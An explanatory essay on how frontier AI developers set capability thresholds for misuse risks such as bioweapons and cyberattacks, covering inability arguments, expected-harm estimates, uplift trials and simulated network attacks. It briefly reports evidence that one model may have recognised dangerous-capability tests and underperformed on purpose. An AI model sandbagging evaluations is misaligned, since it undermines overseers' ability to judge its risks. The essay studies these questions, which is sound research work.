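# Defining capability thresholds for AI misuse: when a model needs stronger safeguards

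## What a capability threshold is for, and why Google DeepMind finds it hard to define

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which its developer must have specified safeguards in place. Developers of the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, publish these thresholds in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The thresholds cover a small class of very bad outcomes, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the help a model might give the people behind them.

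Before releasing a new model, its developer must decide whether to add safeguards. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, or restrict access to vetted customers. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because someone who steals them can often remove the model's refusals with a little more training.

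In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would decide when a model needs stronger safeguards on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, safeguards have drawbacks because they can get in the way of beneficial uses and slow down development. A developer that applied the heaviest safeguards to every model would accept these drawbacks even for the many models that could not do much damage, whoever used them. A threshold marks the point where the risk begins to justify the drawbacks.

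Google faced the choice with Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on September 30, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company gave the model first to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders because the model had advanced cybersecurity abilities, and kept working on guardrails before a wider release.

### Severe harm, and why developers cannot wait for it

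Shah and colleagues define misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This excludes accidents and harm that the system knowingly causes of its own accord. They are concerned with severe harm, meaning an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, but they do not specify exactly which incidents qualify. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly would, and they rule out any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. They think society, not Google DeepMind, should judge the cases in between, so a threshold for severe harm depends on a term that is not fully defined.

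For most risks, Shah and colleagues would rather release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and correct it. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a case where looser rules brought economic gains without making flying less safe. This method fails for severe harm, because the first observation would be the disaster. The developer therefore has to judge a model by what it could help someone do, before anyone has done it. This creates an "evidence dilemma", in which preparation must begin while the evidence is thin, but precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to prove useless or counterproductive.

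### From a threat model to a release decision

The work begins with threat modelling, a practice common in cybersecurity. A threat model describes who might cause harm and why, what path they would take, what the AI system would contribute and how much damage would follow. In one path that worries Shah and colleagues, an AI model guides an amateur through obtaining a dangerous biological agent and then explains how to deploy it. A fuller threat model would specify what money and equipment the amateur has, which agent is involved, at which stages amateurs now fail, and how many people an attack would probably hurt. Researchers can then ask which AI abilities would substantially raise the risk, which safeguards would best block the path, and how robust those safeguards would have to be.

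Shah and colleagues place the capability threshold at the level where someone with access to the model could cause severe harm significantly more easily than with existing tools alone. Such a gain in ability is usually called uplift. The comparison with existing tools matters because a model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to an attacker who owns the textbook, however alarming its answers look.

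Next the developer has to find out where a given model stands. It cannot test the harmful act, so it uses proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for the dangerous activity and range from multiple-choice exams to trials with human participants. Shah and colleagues would like these tests to register gradual progress, for instance through milestones within a long task, because a bare pass or fail gives little notice of what is coming. If the model does badly, the developer can make an inability argument, the case that a model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

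1. To cause this harm along this path, the actor would need the model to provide a certain kind of help.
2. A model able to provide that help would do well on the proxy tasks.
3. This model does badly on them, with its safeguards switched off and after testers have worked hard to bring out its full ability.
4. So the model cannot provide the help, and the developer can release it without heightened safeguards.

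Threat modelling has to support step 1, and the design of the tests has to support step 2. A model can score well on a test and still be of little use to a real attacker in a real laboratory. But if it does score well, the developer can no longer rely on step 3, so the argument fails.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer's argument must instead show that the model's safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level, with evidence from red teams, who attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Either argument can serve as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

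Shah and colleagues call thresholds "decision relevant" because crossing one changes what the developer has to do. Many points on a scale of ability would be interesting to measure but would not require the developer to do anything new. For example, a model might move from undergraduate to doctoral level in biology without making any new safeguard necessary, if the obstacle to an attack is laboratory skill. The threshold belongs where additional safeguards become necessary to keep or release the model safely, so its position depends on conditions in the world as well as on the model.

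The same dependence explains why Shah and colleagues set thresholds only for current and near-future models. They find it hard to anticipate which safeguards would suit abilities far beyond today's, and a threshold without a matching safeguard could not guide a decision. The right threshold also changes as society adapts. If defenders use AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster, a given level of hacking ability does less damage, and a threshold that was right two years earlier may have become too strict. A new tool that supplies a step attackers were missing could make it too lax. Shah and colleagues therefore expect developers to reassess thresholds and safeguards together regularly.

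This approach depends on an assumption Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity, which is that AI ability does not jump by large amounts when its inputs, mainly computing power and research effort, grow gradually. Google DeepMind makes no assumption about the speed of progress in calendar time and thinks it might accelerate sharply. Approximate continuity would let developers postpone work on distant capabilities and still have warning before they appear. If the assumption is wrong, a model could gain an ability before anyone has written a threshold for it.

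### What "meaningfully" leaves open

Shah and colleagues give three reasons it is hard to say whether a model has definitively reached a threshold: thresholds are abstract, developers cannot test the harmful act from start to finish, and they cannot test all the time.

Their example of an abstract threshold is one that a model reaches once its help with building a bioweapon "meaningfully increases" the severe harm an amateur can do. It is hard to design a test for this threshold because its terms can be read in different ways. "Amateur" could cover both a person who has never held a pipette and a chemistry graduate with a rented laboratory, and the same model may be useless to one and decisive for the other. "Bioweapon" could mean a toxin that kills a handful of people or a contagious pathogen that spreads across continents. Only some of these would count as severe harm, and where severe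 harm begins is also unsettled.

It is also hard to define how much help counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is a tenfold increase, and it adds about one successful attack for every 1,100 attempts. Another model raises a better-prepared person's chance from 20 to 30 per cent, which is only a 1.5-fold increase but adds one successful attack for every ten attempts. Which increase is meaningful depends on whether one compares ratios or numbers of attacks, and on how many people would try.

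The example also doesn't specify what the model should be compared with. The general definition uses "existing tools", but those could be a library, a search engine or last year's AI models, and each gives a different answer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that existing evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift disagree about who counts as a non-expert, which threats are in scope, what the baseline is, how to score answers and what result should trigger a decision. This makes the studies very hard to compare. Two teams could test the same model against the same threshold wording and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

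Shah and colleagues believe that threat modelling can answer such questions, but only with "an enormous amount" of it. The answers also matter for the other two difficulties. It would be unethical and too expensive to run an experiment in which an amateur tries to make a bioweapon with a chatbot's help, so a developer might instead check whether the model can help that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Whether the test is a fair substitute depends on what the threshold was supposed to capture. If amateurs fail to make bioweapons because they lack manual skill, a written test measures the wrong thing. A model may also pass the threshold between rounds of testing, so developers try to leave a margin that gives them time to prepare safeguards, but they cannot measure that margin well while the threshold is vague.

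### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind began putting the idea into practice in May 2024, when it published the first version of its safety policy. The central term in the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 17, 2026), is the critical capability level (CCL), a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To identify a CCL, the company analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to such harm and determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

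"Minimal" is a sensible choice for a company that wants to make inability arguments. If an attack path requires certain abilities and a model lacks them, the model can't enable that path, whatever else it can do. A model that has those abilities still only "may" pose the heightened risk at a CCL, because an attacker also needs materials, patience and luck. The weak point is the word "foreseeable", since an inability argument covers only the paths that the threat modellers thought of.

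Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company announcement updated in April 2026, that TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. Among the misuse risks, only CBRN has a TCL so far; cyberattack and harmful manipulation have only CCLs.

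The consequences of reaching a level closely follow the 2025 paper. Under the inability argument, a model that reaches neither kind of level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harm. If a model reaches a misuse level of either kind, the company may release it externally only after judging that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and for a CCL it must also make a safety case. The company may wait until a model reaches a level to choose the particular safeguards because, as Shah and colleagues also argued, it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will require.

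The policy only partly settles what "meaningfully" left open. The CBRN level names low to medium resourced actors, which is wider than "amateur" but still leaves room for argument. It refers to "reference scenarios" for the weapons without describing them. It defines the amount of help as additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure. Google was still using the vague term in practice when its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, described its CBRN threat modelling as a search for scenarios of "meaningful uplift".

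Google DeepMind defines the baseline more definitely, and differently from the paper. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI, whereas Shah and colleagues wrote "existing tools", which by 2026 could include several powerful rival models. A new model can thus reach a CCL even if it only equals its rivals. But the company does consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and poorly safeguarded, its own release probably adds little risk. The strength of the safeguards a threshold triggers can therefore depend on how careful competitors have been. This is defensible as an estimate of what one release changes, but it makes the threshold a weaker commitment than its definition suggests.

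The policy has also changed in the way the paper predicted. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, the first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The policy has since replaced biosecurity with the broader CBRN domain and added harmful manipulation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst writing as frontierrisk welcomes the TCLs but objects that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

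Gemini 4 Argon is an example of that judgment when a model comes close to a threshold. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that, on early evidence, existing frontier models did not meaningfully contribute to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. Eighteen months later, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quoted Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as saying that the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the CCL for cyberattack and, for biological information, the CCL for CBRN. Google added safeguards in response. It did not claim that Argon had reached either level, but it could no longer show that the model was safely below them, and an inability argument depends on showing that.

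## How much help counts as meaningful: expert judgment or expected harm

Google could not show that Argon was safely below two of its thresholds, and neither threshold specifies how much help a model must give to cross it. A developer can settle such a case by keeping the wording general and having experts apply it to each model, or by estimating how much extra harm the model would cause in a year and comparing that estimate with a fixed limit. Google DeepMind and its two main rivals, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rely mostly on expert judgment.

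### How three companies word their thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording. The table below summarises the comparison, using the levels from the current version of Google DeepMind's policy.

| Company and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale"; same baseline, no actor named |
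| OpenAI, High | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; no actor or baseline named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering or synthesis work without a human | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
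| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly helps stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, to do damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | None |

The CB-2 entry gives the April 2026 wording. Anthropic has since updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

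OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds both cover people with little training who get help with known kinds of weapons. Google's level probably covers mostly the same people, but it defines them by their resources, so it could classify a well-funded novice and a microbiologist with no money differently. Google has no higher biological level to compare with OpenAI's Critical or Anthropic's CB-2.

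OpenAI defines its High level for cyber by what the model can do, whereas Google defines its cyber level by the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach High without reaching Google's level, for example because defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. Anthropic once wrote in its policy that cyber abilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold was not yet clear. In February 2026 it dropped the cyber category without having decided on a threshold. It still tests its models' cyber abilities, but no result obliges it to add safeguards.

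### The case for expert judgment

Google DeepMind justifies the subjective element in its assessments by saying that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. When evidence is this thin, a number may only make a guess look like a measurement. In Anthropic's trials with human participants, for example, one model produced a 1.97-fold improvement, just under the company's warning line of twofold, but the sample was small and no confidence interval was reported. A strict rule would treat 1.97 and 2.01 differently, even though the difference was too small for the trials to detect.

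Experts can also act on a suspicion. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the safeguards of its High biological level while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model belonged there. Experts can also respond when threats change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety policy, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the policy's thresholds. Two weeks later the company judged that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes that level more plainly, referring to a model that has "the right tools and access", but experts still have to decide which tools and how much access.

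The CB-2 threshold offers perhaps the best argument for expert judgment, and also a reason to distrust it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, the threshold already applied to its Opus 4.7 model and to "many models already" in existence, because they significantly help people who work on novel weapons. It rejected this reading as a poor match for the risk the policy was meant to address, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. If the literal reading was a mistake, expert judgment kept the company from restricting a model unnecessarily. But the company also decided what its own promise meant after it had seen the model.

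### What outsiders can check

Companies often apply their thresholds using unpublished internal tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would count. It instead requires "a compelling argument" that the risk of catastrophic harm has not significantly increased. Anthropic itself has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and outsiders have less information.

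A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, finds similar gaps in Google's policy in a personal assessment for the Substack newsletter frontierrisk. The policy does not specify when outside experts would take part, what information they would receive, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also does not explain where "significant" CBRN harm ends and "severe" harm begins. Google could fix most of this without a numerical threshold. It could publish its scenarios and commit to outside review, as Anthropic has done for its risk reports under certain conditions.

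Vague thresholds also let a company do less than its rivals while claiming to keep much the same promise, which puts pressure on the rivals to do less too. In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High cyber level, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its threshold policy did not require whatever precautions it took with Mythos.

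The cyber levels in the table don't specify the type of attacker, which leaves even more room for disagreement than the word "amateur" does. One expert could imagine an unskilled fraudster and another an intelligence service.

### Which world to compare the model with

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biological baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Both stay fixed as models improve, so a model that is only slightly better than last year's can still meet a threshold.

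But Google still considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind may also protect a model's weights less strictly than it otherwise recommends if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. OpenAI makes a comparable allowance for "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible.

A sensible reason for this is that withholding a model that attackers could easily replace would do little for safety and would deprive legitimate users of its benefits. Google also argues that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

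The objection is that comparing a model with existing ones makes a rising risk look normal. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each release adds little, but after the fifth, the attacker is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as before the first. Two companies with equally capable models could also each cite the other's weak safeguards to justify their own, and attackers would keep their access unless both companies improved.

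The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold because it counts the whole increase. Marginal risk is still relevant to what a single developer should do next, but Google's policy is flawed because it sets no limit on how much the marginal-risk comparison can excuse.

### Calculating expected harm

A limit on expected harm is called a risk threshold, as distinct from a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues build on two earlier works. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended expected harm as the natural unit for misuse. On their approach, estimates of harm help to set capability thresholds but do not decide releases directly. Murray and colleagues (2025) then gave a method for making the estimates, which starts from attack scenarios and a baseline and uses test scores to estimate what AI adds. The basic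 formula is:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst calculates this for each path of attack, with the model and without any AI, and subtracts the second result from the first. The sum of the differences is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose that without AI, ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success causes 1,000 casualties. Expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 casualties a year. With AI, 12 groups try and each has a 2 per cent chance, so expected harm rises by 140 to 240. If only a tenth as many groups try, both with and without AI, expected harm rises by 14, from 10 to 24. AI doubles the chance of success per attempt in both cases, and a test of the model's ability would give the same result, but the added harm is ten times greater in the first.

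An attacker usually has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. If planning succeeds half the time and laboratory work one time in a hundred, the whole attack succeeds one time in two hundred. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double that chance, but it couldn't raise it further without also helping with the laboratory work. Having several possible routes through a stage raises the chance of passing it, so an estimate that considers only one route will be too low.

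Users of the method must specify the attacker, the baseline and the amount of harm, all of which the companies' wording leaves partly open. Google's levels already refer to "expected harm" but don't include a calculation of it.

### What the numbers show for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues put the annual harm from cybercrime without AI at USD 500 billion. They took this figure from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, which has a 90 per cent confidence interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. They divided the total among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole nation's systems. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. They estimated that the model would add USD 67.9 billion in harm a year if anyone could use it through a public interface.

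The benchmark for acceptable harm is USD 1 billion, taken from SB-53, a California law on catastrophic AI risk. That is about 1.5 per cent of USD 67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. The figure would be about 7 per cent with the low estimate of cybercrime and about 0.7 per cent with the high estimate.

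Anterola and colleagues warn that their inputs are illustrative. They chose the number of attacks of each kind so that the total came to USD 500 billion, and they had no measurements of how well different forms of restricted access keep attackers out. They firmly defend only one result, that public access to such a model exceeds the USD 1 billion benchmark even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime.

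Even that result has little to do with severe harm. About 73 per cent of the USD 67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Shah and colleagues don't count harm that happens regularly as severe, and these crimes happen every day. The four most sophisticated kinds of attack, including disruption of critical infrastructure, together add only about USD 0.25 billion, well under the benchmark. SB-53 also applies its USD 1 billion figure to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small losses. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the benchmark as a rough guide to scale.

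The calculation also doesn't separate dangerous models from much weaker ones. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add USD 49.9 billion a year in expected harm, about fifty times the benchmark. A developer who applied that benchmark would have to restrict the weaker model too.

The calculation counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but assumes AI does not make existing attackers more effective, which makes the total too low. In the casualty example above, this would mean counting only the two extra attempts at 2 per cent, which gives 40 casualties instead of 140. The calculation also leaves out everything AI does for defenders, which makes the total too high. When Anterola and colleagues removed three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attacks to allow for better defence, the total was still USD 30.7 billion. Nobody knows whether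 the errors roughly cancel out.

### Why there is no biological number

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Analysts can correct a poor cyber estimate using breach reports and records of software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide comparable data on the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage. Existing tests can't make up for the missing data, because no single test covers every stage of an attack, leaves room for better models to score higher and has been validated across the industry.

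They do describe the trigger they would like. Experts would estimate, with ranges, how much a model helps at each stage. A simulation would combine the estimates, and safeguards would become necessary if the chance of a complete attack rose by more than a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated results. The increase would have to come from the stages that hold attackers back today, mainly those that need materials or practical skill. Otherwise better planning alone could trigger the safeguards, as in the two-stage example, while the laboratory work remained almost as hard. The stage-by-stage estimates this requires do not yet exist.

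Using expected harm in biology would still require expert judgment, but it would replace one judgment about the word "meaningful" with several narrower ones. Other experts could dispute these one at a time, which makes disagreements easier to locate. But without a record of attacks to compare them with, the narrower estimates could be just as wrong.

### A cyber threshold that turns on one success

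Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on their dollar figures. The number of trials, the software around the model and the amount of text it may process are all fixed in advance. A developer must strengthen safeguards when the lower confidence bound on the model's completion rate is above zero. Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to act in April 2026. The threshold is meant as a minimum for all companies, and any of them could set a stricter one.

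The rule amounts to requiring safeguards after one complete attack, even though the confidence bound is meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the outcome. One success in ten trials gives a lower bound of about 0.003 by their method, which is already above zero. More trials would not bring the bound down to zero, because a model with no chance of success would never succeed even once.

That simpler rule is defensible, since one genuine success shows that the model can complete the attack. A stricter rule would need a minimum success rate above zero. For example, if the lower bound had to exceed 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten. Someone would then have to justify choosing 5 per cent, and Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid that.

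The greater danger is that a capable model fails every trial by chance. If a model completes the attack 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten trials. A developer would need 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The number of trials therefore matters more to this threshold than the confidence bound does. Anterola and colleagues require developers to fix the number in advance but do not specify it.

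## What substitute tests can prove when the real harm cannot be tested

Running more trials reduces the effect of chance on a developer's results, but it does not help if the trials measure the wrong thing. That danger is greatest in biology, where nobody can safely rehearse an attack, so developers have to use harmless tests to judge a harm they cannot observe.

### From a score to a threat

Shah and colleagues list four kinds of test, and each needs a different assumption to connect a score with a real attacker.

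The simplest substitute test is a multiple-choice exam. A developer who relies on one assumes that the dangerous ability is closely correlated with the knowledge a model can convey, which is reasonable only if a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers.

Open questions are harder because the model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. The people who score these answers are usually experts, and an answer they find useful may not help a novice who cannot spot its mistakes or think of the next question.

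In an agent task, the model gets software tools and attempts activities that an attack might require. The developer can see whether the model can act on what it knows, but must still assume that the test environment resembles the real target. Agent tasks are better for testing hacking, which happens on computers, than laboratory work.

Uplift trials compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Shah and colleagues consider them most useful where other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker. Of the substitute tests, these trials come closest to measuring what a threshold is about, but volunteers still stand in for attackers and a safe task for a dangerous one. Some trials also test only planning, and someone with a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic, for example, had participants draft plans for acquiring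 a biological weapon, and used the results to argue that its Claude Sonnet 4 did not need stronger safeguards.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score is evidence of safety only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Shah and colleagues call this capability elicitation. They want a score that reflects what a motivated attacker could achieve with better prompts, further training or more computing time. Testers also switch off the safeguards, because a model that refuses a question scores no better than one that doesn't know the answer.

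Even careful testers can miss a technique that someone discovers later. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by letting models use tools and reason step by step. A developer who had tested the same models without these techniques would have badly underestimated what the models could do. There is always some further way to raise a score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. The cautious choice would be to try harder than any attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this would probably waste effort, and they leave open how much effort is enough.

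A model might also fail a test on purpose. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on whether the model recognised the CBRN tests as tests and deliberately underperformed. According to thezvi, Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and there is evidence both for and against this having affected the results. If it did, the low scores would be weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

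High scores can mislead too, by suggesting help that real users would not get.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

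The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five safe tasks that modelled laboratory skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

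The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI could still have helped or hindered people substantially, because with so few successes the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a cut of about three-quarters in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase.

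The trial was too small because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

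After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also pointed towards some benefit. On the core task that novices managed best, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

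These results leave open whether the help was meaningful. The interval for a typical task includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, the factor Anthropic has used as a warning line in its own trials. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI more than doubled the chance of success is about one in eight. Because a trial can fail to show any effect without ruling out a substantial one, the useful question for a threshold is whether uplift exceeds a chosen amount. Gupta and colleagues built their framework around that question.

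The trial shows that a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to what novices achieve with its help. The models available at the time outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. Models also often gave wrong technical details on one of the harder tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, can't recognise and correct such errors. They also think people with more practice might have got more out of the models than the participants, who had four hours of training.

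Participants in the laboratory did not have to buy materials, set up equipment or join the tasks into one project, which made the work easier than it would be in the real world. But they also could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

The models are also old by now. The trial began with the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Another study, by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, used much the same generation of models. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, novices in that study did better with AI on knowledge tasks related to biological weapons but remained quite ineffective. We can't tell from either study how much a model like Argon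 would help.

### A cyberattack, almost from start to finish

Cyber tests can come much closer to the harm, because an attack on a simulated network uses the same kinds of commands as an attack on a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model must complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take human experts 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring system that groups the steps into nine milestones, so testers can record partial progress, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

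Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

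Ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good, a gap as large as three successes against six would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

The results also depend on how much computing a tester allows, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit. AISI expects that a higher limit would raise scores further, especially for recent models.

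On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI caps the token budget at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the cap, it also succeeded every time on the sixth. A developer who took the capped result as the model's limit would have underestimated what an attacker with a slightly larger token budget could do with it.

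The attacker would not need to be very rich either. The Indian Express gives Argon's launch price as USD 2 per million input tokens and USD 10 per million output tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost at most USD 1,000. Anyone making an inability argument for cyber therefore has to state the test's budget and explain why real attackers would not spend more.

The simulation still leaves out part of a real attack. The networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access already gained. AISI is building tests with active defences, but for now a completed run shows only that a model can carry an attack through an undefended network, not that it could defeat a well-run security team.

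Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the safeguards of its High cyber level, and a catastrophe could be unlikely in any given month but still likely enough to justify precautions. The lack of a catastrophe does count against treating a high score as a prediction of immediate disaster.

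### Who has to prove what

Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so a developer needs a rule for uncertain cases. The developer can add safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or wait until the evidence shows that it has.

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution, with stricter protections than it applied to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic later explained that because Opus 4 had done better on tests, the company could not confidently rule out the model helping people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. The limits on what the model could say covered only a narrow set of tasks related to those weapons.

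OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks for the user. According to *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices create dangerous biological agents. It also thought that a successful attacker would probably need to keep asking for help over weeks or months. That gave it a practical reason to add monitoring early, since it would have many chances to notice the attacker. Its later decision to protect GPT-5 without "definitive evidence" followed the same rule.

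The best argument for precaution in biology is that we may never have conclusive proof that a model lets a novice make a weapon, because getting it would require letting a novice make one. Safer evidence is slow and ambiguous. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their study's last session, when newer models were already available. Under a rule that required proof, a developer could have released several generations of models without extra safeguards while the researchers were still analyzing their results.

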